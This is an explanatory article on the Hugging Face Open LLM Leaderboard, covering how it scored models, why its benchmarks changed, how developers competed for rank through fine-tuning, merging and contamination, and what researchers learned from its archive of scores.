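# The Influence of the Hugging Face Open LLM Leaderboard on Open Models and Evaluation Science

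## What the leaderboard was and how it scored models

The Open LLM Leaderboard was a public ranking of language models. Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts machine-learning models and datasets, ran it from 2023 until March 2025. It covered open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Anyone could submit a model, and Hugging Face ran every submission through the same tests on its own computers and published the results in a table that ranked models by their average score. It tested more than 11,000 models in total, according to its *OpenEvals* page.

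A large language model (LLM) takes in text and calculates the probability of each possible next piece of text. It does this using numbers called parameters, or weights, and a large model has billions of them. Companies such as Meta and Alibaba release base models, which are trained on general text. Other people adapt these models by fine-tuning them, which means training them further on a smaller, chosen dataset.

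To compare the results, developers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a rule for scoring the answers. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), the standard benchmark for years, consists of four-option questions in 57 subjects. One question asks how glucose gets into a muscle cell. An evaluation harness is the software that gives a model the questions and scores its output. Hugging Face used the Language Model Evaluation Harness, which the non-profit research lab EleutherAI created.

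### The trouble with published scores

The leaderboard began as an internal tool. In 2023 a Hugging Face team working on reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training models on people's judgements of their answers, wanted to reproduce and compare the scores of several published models. *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again*, Hugging Face's June 2024 announcement of version 2, describes this as nearly impossible. Developers published scores without the code that produced them, and mostly chose prompts and settings that favoured their own models. Readers couldn't tell whether a gap between two such scores came from the models or from the tests. The team therefore ran a few models itself, giving each the same questions in the same order.

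Clémentine Fourrier, the lead maintainer, described the early months in Latent Space's *Benchmarks 201*, a podcast interview from July 2024. Edward Beeching and Lewis Tunstall of the original team chose the tests based on which ones the big papers of the time reported. They evaluated the first models by hand. The page became popular so quickly that after about six weeks Fourrier and the engineer Nathan Habib took it over and turned it into a proper service.

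The leaderboard never ranked closed models. Hugging Face's *FAQ* for version 1 explained that a company can change a model behind its online interface at any time, which makes an old score wrong, and that Hugging Face could not run such a model on its own machines.

### From upload to public result

To get a score under version 2, a developer uploaded the model to Hugging Face and then filled in a form. The form recorded the model's exact revision, the numerical precision of its weights (16-bit or 4-bit, for example) and whether the harness should put the questions in a chat template, the layout that a conversational model expects. The model had to work with a stable release of Transformers, Hugging Face's software library, because the company did not want to run strangers' code on its cluster. According to Hugging Face's *FAQ* for version 2, a public request file then showed the submission's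 status and the submitter's name.

Version 1 mostly evaluated models in the order they were submitted, which worked badly when users submitted many variants at once. Version 2 let logged-in users vote, and the models with the most votes went first. Waits could be long under both versions because the leaderboard had no machines of its own. It used spare time on Hugging Face's research cluster at the lowest priority, so its jobs stopped whenever another project needed the machines. Fourrier told Latent Space that evaluating a model with 7 billion parameters took about two hours and one with 70 billion about 20. Fourrier put the public rental price of comparable hardware at about $100 an hour, or roughly $2,000 for the larger model. Hugging Face's own cost was much lower, since the machines would otherwise have been idle.

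Some submissions never got that far. In *Missing submission from pending queue*, a discussion thread from July 2023, several users reported that their models had vanished from the queue within minutes, and Fourrier asked them to check that the files would load. Models usually disappeared because their files failed to load. If the cluster was at fault, Hugging Face ran the model again.

When a model's turn came, the cluster ran it through the harness, using the same revision of the code, the same settings and the same type of hardware for every model. This kept the entries comparable. But EleutherAI kept improving its harness, so people who tested a model with a newer version got scores that differed from the leaderboard's.

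The public table showed the average, and a separate dataset held the text and score of each question. Ryan Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, an Oxford master's thesis that draws on these data, notes that Hugging Face made results public and immutable to discourage developers from reporting only their good ones. However, a developer could ask the maintainers to remove an entry and then submit an updated model.

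### Two ways to get an answer from a model

Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* (2023) explains the harness's two main ways of determining a model's answer.

The first is to compare probabilities. A model handles text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and after reading a prompt it assigns a probability to every token it knows. The harness takes each listed option in turn and looks up how probable the model finds each of its tokens as a continuation of the question. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole option. In practice the harness adds their logarithms, because the products become too small for a computer to handle well:

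log P(option) = log p(token 1) + log p(token 2) + … + log p(last token)

The option with the highest total log-probability counts as the model's answer. This puts long options at a disadvantage, because each extra token multiplies the option's probability by a number below 1. For some benchmarks, the harness corrects for this by dividing the total by the option's length, which can change the answer. Suppose one option has two tokens with probabilities 0.5 and 0.4, and another has four tokens with probabilities of 0.6 each. The first option has the higher total probability (0.20 against 0.13), but the second has the higher average log-probability per token (−0.51 against −0.80).

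The second way is to let the model write an answer. The harness picks a token, adds it to the prompt, and repeats this until the answer is complete. It then uses a rule to extract the final answer from the text and compares it with the correct one.

The methods can give the same model different scores. Scoring by option probabilities always gives a model one of the listed answers, even when it would have written something else. Hugging Face gives the example of a model whose most probable next word is "Zygote" on a question with options A to D. If the model assigns A a higher probability than B, C and D, and A is right, it gets the point, though it would have got nothing if it had been asked to write its answer. Hugging Face suspected that this helps weaker models too much. When answers are written, a model can solve the problem and still lose the point because the extraction rule fails to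 find the solution.

To save compute, the leaderboard scored five of the six benchmarks in version 1 and four of the six in version 2 by comparing the probabilities a model assigned to the answer options. Fourrier explained that this takes far less compute than generating text and is easier to run in large batches.

### The benchmarks, and why they changed

Version 1 started with four multiple-choice benchmarks: MMLU; ARC, a set of school science questions; HellaSwag, in which the model picks the most sensible continuation of a short scene; and TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. Hugging Face later added Winogrande, in which the model picks which of two words fits a gap in a sentence, and GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school maths problems according to Obot AI's 2024 guide, *Open LLM Leaderboard*.

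By June 2024 the maintainers had three complaints about this set. First, some benchmarks were saturated. The best models had reached the human baseline on HellaSwag, MMLU and ARC, so scores no longer distinguished between them. Second, Hugging Face saw signs of contamination, the presence of benchmark questions or close copies of them in training data. This especially affected GSM8K and TruthfulQA, which some fine-tuning datasets included. Third, MMLU and GSM8K had errors. Researchers had found wrong answers in MMLU's answer key, and a formatting rule in GSM8K penalised wordy models.

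Fourrier went further in the interview, arguing that a model that beats the human score on MMLU must have learned the test's mistakes, because some of the questions people "fail" have a wrong official answer. This is possible, but a model can also beat the human score by correctly answering questions that the test-takers got wrong, so a high score alone does not prove contamination.

Version 2 replaced all six benchmarks. The settings below come from Hugging Face's documentation. "Worked examples" are solved questions that the harness places before the test question.

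| Benchmark | Content | Scoring method | Worked examples | Options per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Explicit instructions, such as including a certain keyword | Generated text | 0 | None |
| BBH (BIG-Bench Hard) | 23 tasks in logic, arithmetic and language on which models originally did worse than people | Option probabilities | 3 | 2 to 19 |
| MATH Level 5 | The hardest problems in a collection from high-school competitions | Generated text | 4 | None |
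| GPQA | Biology, physics and chemistry questions by experts at PhD level | Option probabilities | 0 | 4 |
| MuSR | Murder mysteries and other puzzles of about 1,000 words | Option probabilities | 0 | 2, 3 or 5 |
| MMLU-Pro | A harder version of MMLU, with expert review | Option probabilities | 5 | Up to 10 |

Hugging Face kept only the hardest level of MATH, partly because the full dataset would have taken several hours to run on even a small model. One attraction of GPQA was that readers must log in and accept conditions before they can see the questions. Fourrier acknowledged that anyone with an account could get in, and that the restriction was meant to stop programs that collect web text. It therefore guards against accidental contamination but does little to prevent deliberate contamination. Few models did better than chance on MuSR, so it was of little use for comparing most of them,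 as a saturated benchmark would be.

### Normalised scores

Version 1 averaged raw percentages, as Fourrier confirmed when Abulaphia, in *are benchmark scores normalised to a baseline?*, raised the question. That treats 50% on a two-option test as a respectable result, although coin-flipping achieves it. Version 2 rescaled every score so that guessing gets 0 and a perfect result gets 100:

normalised score = 100 × (score − chance) / (100 − chance)

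Any score below chance becomes 0. Chance is 100 divided by the number of options on multiple-choice tests, and 0 on tests where the model writes its answer.

Normalising scores against chance can reverse a ranking. For example, model A might score 0 on a test with written answers and 52 on a test with two options per question, while model B scores 10 and 40. A ranks higher on the raw averages, 26 to 25. Normalisation leaves the written-test scores unchanged. On the two-option test, where guessing would score about 50, A's 52 becomes 100 × 2/50 = 4, and B's 40 becomes 0 because it is below chance. B then ranks higher, with an average of 5 to A's 2.

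The formula also changes how much each benchmark counts. Above chance, one raw point is worth 2 normalised points on a two-option test, 1.33 with four options, 1.11 with ten, and 1 on a test with written answers. For example, Meta's Llama-2-7B got 18.61% of MMLU-Pro right, according to the forum thread *Can't reproduce Open LLM Leaderboard v2 normalized scores*. That is 8.61 points above chance out of a possible 90, or 9.57 after normalisation.

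For benchmarks with several parts, Hugging Face normalised each part's score separately and then averaged the results. A maintainer explained this when Ilyasch2, in *Raw results to normalized results*, could not reproduce the MuSR figures. The order affects the score because chance differs between the parts of MuSR. It is 50% for the murder mysteries, 33.3% for team allocation and 20% for object placement. Any part score below chance was set to 0, so a model that guessed every answer would score slightly above 0 on average.

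MMLU-Pro had a similar small bias. In *Normalization for MMLU-Pro doesn't make sense*, ekurtic pointed out that about 17% of its questions have fewer than ten options, while the formula assumed ten for all of them. A maintainer agreed but defended the choice as a practical simplification.

Scores on the new scale were much lower. When version 2 launched, the top model, Alibaba's Qwen2-72B-Instruct, averaged 43.02, and Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct came second with 36.67. Some models moved by as many as 50 places. Latent Space attributed these moves mainly to overfitting or contamination on the old tests, which may be right for particular models. But Hugging Face had also changed the questions and the averaging, and either change could move a model without any contamination.

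### Scale and closure

In the ten months to June 2024, the leaderboard drew more than 2 million unique visitors, and around 300,000 people used it each month. Version 1 evaluated about 7,400 models. Version 2 had evaluated 4,576 when it closed, and Kearns counts 64 architectures among them, with sizes from under 1 billion to over 140 billion parameters. Both model totals count entries, many of which are close variants of one another. The results of version 1 remain public in Hugging Face's *Open LLM Leaderboard Archive*.

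In the July 2024 interview, Fourrier expected a third version to follow once models had outgrown the second, but none did. Hugging Face stopped taking submissions on 13 March 2025, and Fourrier announced the end in a post titled "It's been a wild ride, folks". According to Kearns, the leaderboard ended because it had become obsolete, as models were getting better at extended reasoning and agentic work (tasks carried out over many steps), which the six benchmarks did not assess. The scoring method was part of the problem, because on the four benchmarks that used option probabilities, the harness took a model's answer before the model could write out any reasoning.

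The next day, burtenshaw posted a list of recommended, more specialised leaderboards on Hugging Face and welcomed the change because evaluation would no longer depend on a single company. One user replied angrily that the alternatives mainly covered the big providers' models, leaving independent developers with nowhere to compare their own.

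## How competition for rank shaped open models

In 2023 anyone could upload a language model to Hugging Face's website, but few people would find it. Nathan Lambert, who worked on the early leaderboard, wrote that autumn in the Interconnects newsletter article *In defense of the open LLM leaderboard* that an unknown developer's model starts with almost no downloads, and that a small start-up can't easily afford the computing time for a broad set of tests. The leaderboard tested models for free and listed those with good scores near the top of a very popular page.

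Fourrier told Latent Space that start-ups sometimes wrote to thank the leaderboard's maintainers, saying that their rank had won them a funding round, though their investors may have had other reasons. Community members submitted most of the models in version 1, and Fourrier thought their wish to climb the leaderboard was one reason scores rose so fast.

Training a large base model takes millions of dollars, while fine-tuning an existing one can cost a few hundred or less. The cheapest way to rise in the ranking was therefore to take a strong base model, make many variants and submit the promising ones. The leaderboard ranked models by their average score on six tests, so developers could also gain by concentrating on whichever test was easiest to improve. Ten extra points on TruthfulQA raised a version 1 average by 1.67 points, even if no other score improved.

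### Falcon and the value of first place

The Technology Innovation Institute (TII), a government-backed research centre in Abu Dhabi, publicized its leaderboard rank heavily. In May 2023 its 40-billion-parameter model Falcon 40B overtook Meta's LLaMA. TII's press release, *UAE's Falcon 40B Dominates Leaderboard* (2023), called Hugging Face "the world's definitive independent verifier of AI models" and presented the result as earning the country a place in generative AI. Another TII release called Falcon the "World's Top-Ranked AI Model", although the leaderboard did not test closed models such as GPT-4. Part of Falcon's lead depended on the MMLU score that the leaderboard had given LLaMA, which users soon disputed.

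Falcon 180B followed in September. TII's *Technology Innovation Institute Introduces World's Most Powerful Open LLM* (2023) listed the model's first place on the leaderboard in its first bullet point. The Decoder's *Falcon 180B open-source language model outperforms GPT-3.5 and Llama 2* (2023) put it just ahead of Meta's Llama 2, whose largest version had 70 billion parameters. TII had used four times as much computing power as Meta. TII claimed first place again when it launched the much smaller Falcon 3 models, this time among models of similar size.

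Lambert, who had talked to Falcon 180B's developers, thought the ranking left out most of what mattered about the model. Its training data contained little code or mathematics, which would make it hard to fine-tune for those subjects, but it was good at conversation. Lambert blamed TII's messaging for the exaggeration. That seems fair, although ranking models by a single average makes it easy to oversell the top one.

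### Useful models or useless ones?

The research firm SemiAnalysis accused Hugging Face of hurting open-source AI by misleading developers into building models that were "useless for real usage", in a passage that Lambert quoted. SemiAnalysis's founder, Dylan Patel, later added that people were fine-tuning models on TruthfulQA's answers and then announcing that the models had matched GPT-4. He wanted Hugging Face to use much better tests or take the leaderboard down.

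Lambert, who acknowledged that he was biased as a contributor to the project, replied that few users were being misled. Companies with small AI teams used the leaderboard to find candidate models and then ran their own tests. The most practical of them looked mainly at base models to avoid most of the noise among the fine-tuned ones. Users could also inspect the published results, and some plotted MMLU scores against model size and reported suspicious outliers. Lambert also argued that even imperfect independent tests were a useful check on the scores developers published themselves.

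Hugging Face later provided some evidence for both sides. By June 2024 it had found that the community rarely used many of the models it had evaluated, including some at the top of the table. People mostly used new base models and a few good chat models. This suggests that, as Lambert said, users weren't simply adopting whatever ranked first. It also suggests that developers had put a lot of work into models that few people wanted. However, low use is normal on the site, where Hugging Face (2026) reported that about half of all models had fewer than 200 downloads.

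### Merging and long chains of variants

Model merging made variants even easier to produce. The simplest method averages the weights of two models, so if a weight is 0.30 in one and 0.50 in the other, the merged model gets 0.40. This needs no training data and very little computing power. It works best when both models were fine-tuned from the same base, because fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly. Two models trained separately from scratch can store the same information in different places, so averaging them usually produces a model that outputs nonsense.

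Another kind of merging stacks layers. A language model processes text through a series of layers, each of which adjusts the numbers it receives from the one before. Hobbyists found that they could stack layers from two related models to make a larger model that still produced coherent text. One well-known example, Goliath, combined two 70-billion-parameter models into one with about 120 billion parameters.

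Developers built on each other's work. One person might fine-tune a base model, another might merge the result with a third person's model, and someone else might fine-tune the merged model. Hugging Face found highly ranked models with more than 20 such steps behind them and called them fascinating and impressive. But if one developer deletes a dataset or doesn't record a step, nobody can reconstruct what went into the final model or which step helped. And if each developer chooses a model to build on by its leaderboard score, changes that happen to suit the leaderboard's particular questions can accumulate.

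### RYS-XLarge: first place without training

In 2024 a model called RYS-XLarge reached first place without any new training. Its creator, the hobbyist David Noel Ng, described the method under the username dnhkng in *How I topped the HuggingFace open LLM leaderboard on two gaming GPUs* (2026). Ng started with a fine-tuned version of Alibaba's Qwen2-72B, which has 80 layers, and repeated a block of seven in the middle, so the model ran through those layers twice. This made the model slower and increased its size to about 78 billion parameters, but the added weights were all copies of existing ones.

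These are the normalised scores of the starting model and RYS-XLarge:

| Benchmark | Starting model | RYS-XLarge | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 81.63 | 79.96 | −1.67 |
| BBH | 57.33 | 58.77 | +1.44 |
| MATH Level 5 | 36.03 | 38.97 | +2.94 |
| GPQA | 17.45 | 17.90 | +0.45 |
| MuSR | 20.15 | 23.72 | +3.57 |
| MMLU-Pro | 49.05 | 49.20 | +0.15 |
| Average | 43.61 | 44.75 | +1.14 |

The IFEval score fell, although Ng wrote in a 2026 summary that performance had improved on every benchmark. MATH and MuSR account for nearly all of the net gain.

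Whether this was gaming depends largely on how Ng chose the seven layers. Ng tried many starting and ending points and compared the resulting models on arithmetic questions and a test of emotional judgement, neither of which was on the leaderboard. Copying layers also can't give a model benchmark answers it hasn't already seen. RYS-XLarge is therefore quite different from a model trained on test questions, though it would have inherited any contamination from its parent.

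According to Ng, the early layers translate text into an internal form, the middle layers do the reasoning, and the late layers translate the result back into text. Training supposedly organises the middle layers into blocks that work only as a whole. In Ng's experiments, repeating a single layer did nothing and repeating too many made the model worse.

Later research supports this only in part. In *Layer Duplication in LLMs*, Eyal, Dershowitz and Bar (2025) repeated single attention layers in four small models with 70 million to 1 billion parameters. Attention layers relate the words of a text to one another. The models were tested on ten language and reasoning tasks without further training. When a layer from the first tenth of the model was repeated once, scores rose by an average of 8.8% relative to the original. Repeating middle layers gave mixed results, and repeating late layers tended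 to lower scores. So repetition can help without training, but here it worked with single layers and in a different part of the model.

*CircuitProbe* (Panuganti, 2026) tested models with repeated blocks on 250 questions. Scores rose by 0.4 to 4.8 points in three Qwen2.5 models with up to 3 billion parameters, and by 10 points in the 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLlama. They fell by 1.6 and 5.6 points in two models with about 7 billion parameters. With so few questions, the standard error of a score near 50% is about 3 points, so chance could explain most of these changes. *CircuitProbe* also found that a repeated block could raise Mistral-7B-Instruct's score on a narrow reasoning test from 29.4% to 70.6%, but the model did worse on the broader test. *Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers* (2026) found modest but consistent gains from running some layers of already trained models more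 than once.

On this evidence, Ng's technique works, but its benefits vary a lot between models and the theory behind it is unproven. Other developers found it useful for improving their rank. According to Ng, the top four models on the closed leaderboard are all descendants of RYS-XLarge.

### Test questions in training data

Contamination, or training on benchmark data, was a more direct way to get a misleading score, and it could happen by accident. Developers often fine-tune models on large question-and-answer datasets assembled by others, and some of these included GSM8K or TruthfulQA.

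TruthfulQA has 817 questions and no separate training set, so a model that trains on any of them has seen part of the test. GSM8K has about 7,500 training problems and 1,319 test problems. Training on the test problems can teach a model the answers. Using the training problems is legitimate and doesn't reveal the test answers, but it gives the model practice with this style of problem, which can raise its GSM8K score more than its general ability in mathematics.

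Merging could spread contamination. Someone who merged a contaminated model with a clean one might get a higher TruthfulQA score without ever seeing the dataset responsible. Users caught some of these models, and some were withdrawn after discussion. But users were most likely to notice extreme scores, and a small boost on one benchmark could easily look like normal progress.

### What the version 2 re-ranking can show

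The switch to version 2 in June 2024 looked like a way to expose models that had overfitted, meaning they had improved on the old tests without a matching gain in general ability. Some models moved by as many as 59 places, according to *Challenging Human-Level Models*, a DeepLearning.AI news article. Hugging Face also found models with high scores on GSM8K that scored close to zero on MATH Level 5.

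Overfitting would produce this result, but there are other explanations. MATH Level 5 is much harder than GSM8K, so a model can be good at grade-school problems and still fail at competition problems. MATH Level 5 also requires answers in a strict format. Hugging Face noticed that chat models sometimes did considerably worse on MATH than the base models they came from, apparently because they wrote too much. Several other models, mostly from the Chinese company 01.AI, did well on MATH after scoring 0 on GSM8K because of a flaw in its old formatting rule.

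The first version 2 table also covered a different group of models, because Hugging Face began with a hand-picked list that did not yet include most community fine-tunes and merged models. Five of the old top ten kept fairly stable positions: Qwen2-72B-Instruct, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, Yi-1.5-34B-Chat, Command R+ and Smaug-72B. Four came from companies that train their own base models, while Smaug was a fine-tune by the start-up Abacus.AI.

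The re-ranking therefore shows that many version 1 positions did not carry over to other tests. It can't show how much of this was due to overfitting, because the tests and the way scores were averaged had also changed. A cleaner experiment would have used new questions of the same kind and difficulty, scored in the same way. A model that did much worse on these than on the original questions would probably have been overfitted.

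### Picking the best of many

A developer can also get an inflated score without any contamination, by making many variants and keeping the winner. Any test contains some luck. If a model has a 40% chance of getting each question right and the test has 1,324 questions, as MATH Level 5 does, the standard error of its score is:

√(0.40 × 0.60 / 1,324) = 0.0135, or about 1.35 points

Suppose a developer makes 20 equally good variants with independent errors. The highest of 20 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard errors above the mean, so the top-scoring variant will score about 1.87 × 1.35 = 2.5 points too high. With 1,000 such variants, the expected gain is about 4.4 points. The variants need not come from one developer, because ranking thousands of submissions puts the lucky ones near the top.

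Real variants gain less because models from the same base tend to get the same questions right and wrong, so their scores vary less. If the correlation between their errors is 0.75, the gain from 20 variants halves to about 1.3 points. Averaging six benchmarks also reduces the gain, because a variant that is lucky on one test may be unlucky on another. But small gains matter when the leaders are close. RYS-XLarge improved on its parent by only 1.14 points.

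Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one, had a similar problem. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that the site let some companies test several models privately and publish only the score they preferred. Meta had tested 27 variants before releasing Llama 4. When the researchers submitted two identical copies of one model as an experiment, the copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097.

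The identical copies had margins of error of about 20 points each. If these are 95% intervals, choosing the best of 27 equally good models would add about 20 points by luck alone. The researchers' simulation is harder to rely on because they report a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. Many of the researchers worked for Cohere, which had models on the site.

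Singh and colleagues wanted Chatbot Arena to publish every score permanently. Hugging Face already did so for most submissions, so readers could see how many variants a developer had entered. But because the harness and most of the questions were public, developers could still test as many variants as they liked on their own machines and submit only the best one.

### Changes to the rules and to releases

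Hugging Face responded to the large number of variants by changing which models it tested first. It introduced votes and created a "maintainer's choice" list of models, selected by its staff and the community, that received priority and were highlighted in the table. The list included models from large companies such as Meta and Google, start-ups such as Mistral, volunteer groups and some individuals. The list helped readers find models that people actually used, but made the leaderboard a little less useful to the unknown developers who had benefited most from it.

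The leaderboard probably also affected how developers reported results. Its settings gave them a common set of tests that others could repeat. TII's press release announcing Falcon 40B's first place, for example, listed all four benchmarks and the number of worked examples in each. Major papers already used these benchmarks, so the leaderboard made an existing habit more consistent and easier to check. It didn't end selective reporting, since companies could still choose which other scores to publish beside their rank.

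The Open LLM Leaderboard's clearest influence on evaluation was through other leaderboards that copied its design. *Understanding LLM Development Through Longitudinal Study* (Park and Kim, 2024) analysed the Open Ko-LLM Leaderboard, which applied the design to Korean and evaluated 1,769 models in its first year. Unlike the original, the Korean leaderboard kept its test questions private, but the best scores on its versions of HellaSwag and TruthfulQA still reached 80 within about six months. Some of the tests were adapted from public English ones, so models may have seen similar material.

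### LLaMA, cheap fine-tuning and the leaderboard

Open models would have multiplied in 2023 even without a leaderboard. Meta released LLaMA that February, giving developers a much stronger base model. Fine-tuning was also getting cheaper through methods such as LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the model's original ones unchanged. Someone with a single graphics card could adapt a model that had cost millions of dollars to train.

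The Korean data suggest that base models mattered more than the competition. When a new base model raised the top score, fine-tuned models improved by a similar amount about a week later. After April 2024 the base models stopped improving, and so did the fine-tuned ones, even though people were still submitting to the leaderboard.

Developers kept making variants after the leaderboard closed. A year later, Hugging Face hosted more than 113,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen family alone, about ten times as many models as the leaderboard had tested. The leaderboard more plausibly affected the kinds of variants people made than the number. It rewarded small gains on a few benchmarks and showed developers which models to copy, as with the descendants of RYS-XLarge. But there is no comparable community without a leaderboard, so nobody can say how many of the merged models and long chains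 of derived models would have appeared anyway.

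## What researchers learned from the archive of scores

The leaderboard left behind an unusually large set of comparable results. The simplest version is a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. Hugging Face's archive of version 1 is much more detailed, with 7,059 datasets, nearly all of which hold a single model's results down to individual questions. Researchers can therefore compare two models' scores and see whether they made the same mistakes. They can also look up each model's size, architecture and submission date, and often its base model.

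Such data were rare because the scores developers published themselves weren't comparable. Ryan Burnell and colleagues, whose 2023 study Kearns reviews, had only 29 models when they tried to work out which abilities lay behind benchmark scores. Kearns says the leaderboard is almost certainly the largest public database of such results.

### Is there one general ability?

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists describe this pattern with a latent factor, an unobserved quantity that they infer from the way scores rise and fall together. In the simplest version, each person has one factor value and each test has a loading, which measures how strongly the factor affects it:

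score = loading × factor + error

If two tests have loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 and their scores are standardized, the factor produces a correlation of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 between them. Each test's error term covers luck and anything that only that test measures.

Principal component analysis is a similar method without an error term. It finds the weighted sum of scores that varies most between models, then a second sum that captures as much as possible of the remaining variation, and so on. Either method can find one dominant dimension, but researchers still have to work out what it represents, which could be general ability or just model size.

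In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), Ilić and Gignac looked for a general factor in the version 1 scores. For a later revision, they downloaded the scores of 3,862 models in March 2024 and removed near-duplicates, leaving 591. The average correlation between their 12 tests was 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 between mental tests in people. A general factor explained 65.6% of the variance in scores, while in people it usually explains 40% to 50%.

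The choice of tests probably inflated these figures. Nine of the 12 tests came from MMLU, and its three sets of knowledge questions correlated with one another at 0.98 or more. Ilić and Gignac had expected to find four narrower abilities under the general one, but that model didn't work, so they chose a different structure after looking at the data. They called their factor "artificial general ability" and left open whether it reflected intelligence or just learned knowledge.

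Developers can predict what a large model will be able to do by training several smaller ones and extending the trend, but this is expensive. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) set out to make such predictions using models that other people had already trained. They collected scores for 77 base models from 21 families, which are sets of models that a developer trains in a similar way at different sizes. The scores came from version 1 of the leaderboard and from EvalPlus, a programming leaderboard, and the researchers ran the harness themselves where they needed more.

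The first principal component explained nearly 80% of the variance, and the first three explained about 97%. The first was roughly an average of all the scores. Within each family, it rose in a straight line with the logarithm of the computing power used in training:

capability = a × log(compute) + b

The values of a and b differ between model families because some developers get more out of the same computing power. A second equation, shared by all families, converts capabilities into a score on a harder task. Since the capabilities come from benchmark scores, this equation works even for a model whose training details are secret. Ruan and colleagues used only models weaker than GPT-3.5 to accurately predict how well GPT-4 would do on tasks that require an AI agent to take a series of actions.

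A few numbers can therefore summarise benchmark scores well enough to make useful predictions. But the first component may not be an ability in the psychological sense, because the 77 models differed enormously in the computing power used to train them, which raises scores on almost every test.

Kearns suspected that both groups' results mostly reflected model size. To check, Kearns analyzed the scores of 4,395 models from version 2 on 19 subtasks of BBH, which range from logic puzzles to detecting sarcasm. An ordinary factor analysis found one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the subtasks' shared variance. Model size predicted 47% of the variation in this factor.

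Kearns then built a statistical model in which a language model's size affects several latent abilities, which in turn produce its scores. The statistical model also used scores transformed to account for guessing and for the way scores level off near 100%. The dominant factor disappeared, and the three largest factors now explained 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance. Kearns concluded that the general factor was an illusion created by size.

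But another of Kearns's results undermines this conclusion. With transformed scores and no information about size, the three largest factors explained 41%, 37% and 14%, almost the same as when size was included. So the transformation split the dominant factor. A simpler calculation gives a better idea of how much size matters. The average correlation between subtasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48 when Kearns subtracted the score predicted from each model's size. Size explains part of the correlation, but much of it remains, perhaps because some models had more or better training data.

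Kearns also compared the new model's predictions with those of Ruan and colleagues' method. Each method learned from 18 subtasks and from the lowest 80% of scores on the remaining one, then predicted the top 20%. The new model had an average squared error of 1.156, compared with 1.473 for the earlier method, but the improvement wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.637). About 70% of it came from a single subtask. Kearns's test treated the two sets of errors as unrelated, although both methods predicted the same 19 subtasks. A paired test on the published errors is more suitable and gives a p-value of about 0.18, so the improvement could still easily be due to chance. Both methods did far better than predicting from size alone, which had an average error of 3.561.

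### Models that make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied the answers that 349 models on version 2 gave to 12,032 multiple-choice questions. For each pair of models, it looked only at the questions that both got wrong. The two models chose the same wrong option 42.3% of the time on average, compared with 12.7% if they had picked wrong options at random. Every pair agreed more often than chance would predict. On HELM, a Stanford University leaderboard whose questions had three wrong options each, the average was 60%, compared with 33% by chance.

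Agreement between two models was 6.6 percentage points higher if they had the same developer and 7.6 points higher if they shared an architecture. Models of similar size also agreed more. So did accurate models, even when they had different developers and architectures. If both models in a pair were one standard deviation more accurate than average, their expected agreement was 5 points higher. Together, the factors Kim and colleagues measured explained 34% of the variation in agreement between pairs.

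Models may choose the same wrong answers because they learned the same mistakes from similar training data. But some wrong options are much more plausible than others, so models could agree more often than random guessing would predict even without shared training data. People who get a question wrong often choose the same wrong answer too. Errors in the answer key can also inflate agreement, because two models that both give the correct answer then appear to make the same mistake. This would affect accurate models most, as they make fewer real mistakes. Some of the link between accuracy and agreement may therefore come from flaws in the test.

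Shared mistakes cause practical problems whatever their origin. Developers often use one model to mark another's answers. Kim and colleagues found that a model used this way overestimated the accuracy of weaker models, because it marked wrong answers as correct when it would have given the same answers itself. The bias was especially strong when the two models shared a developer or architecture. Taking the most common answer from several models also helps less when they tend to make the same mistakes.

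### Size, training data and architecture

Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, combined data from both versions of the leaderboard to find out whether different skills improve with scale in the same way. They used 285 models from 170 families, counting the fine-tuned versions of a base model as a separate family. Their statistical model had four latent skills, each tied to a benchmark chosen to represent it. The table gives their estimates of how strongly each skill rises with the logarithms of model size and the amount of training data.

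| Skill | Benchmark | Effect of model size | Effect of training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | MATH Level 5 | 0.43 | 0.77 |
| Instruction following | IFEval | 0.19 | 0.32 |
| Common sense | HellaSwag | 0.84 | 0.38 |
| Logic and language | BBH | 0.66 | 0.45 |

Math scores depended more on training data, while common-sense scores depended more on model size. Instruction-following scores were less strongly linked to either, probably because models mostly learn to follow instructions during fine-tuning.

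These differences affect how a developer should divide a fixed amount of computation between model size and training data. With about 6.4 × 10²² arithmetic operations, the estimated best model for mathematics would have 0.7 billion parameters and train on 15 trillion tokens. The best one for common sense would have 71 billion parameters and train on only 0.15 trillion tokens. Both estimates are at the limits that Cai and colleagues set for the amount of training data, so they suggest which way to shift the balance but not how far.

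Cai and colleagues also used smaller models to predict the scores of models from the same families that they had left out. Nearly all the real scores fell within the 95% prediction intervals, but the intervals for GPQA and MuSR were wide because scores on these tests didn't rise steadily with model size.

Only 98 of the 285 models had results from both versions of the leaderboard, so much of the combined table was empty. Cai and colleagues had to assume that, among models with the same skills, whether a score was missing did not depend on what it would have been. The four skills they identified don't rule out a general factor, because separate skills can still be correlated. Across model families, for example, the logic and language skill correlated above 0.5 with both mathematics and common sense.

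In *From Parameters to Performance*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) studied how a model's design relates to its scores. They matched about 6,000 sets of version 1 scores with files describing each model's design, then predicted the scores using a random forest, a method that combines many decision trees. The share of variation it explained ranged from 58% on TruthfulQA to 81% on MMLU. Size and release date mattered most to the predictions. Among the other design features, the number of layers mattered most for ARC, HellaSwag and Winogrande. The width of the feed-forward layers, where models seem to store much of their factual knowledge, mattered most for MMLU, GSM8K and TruthfulQA.

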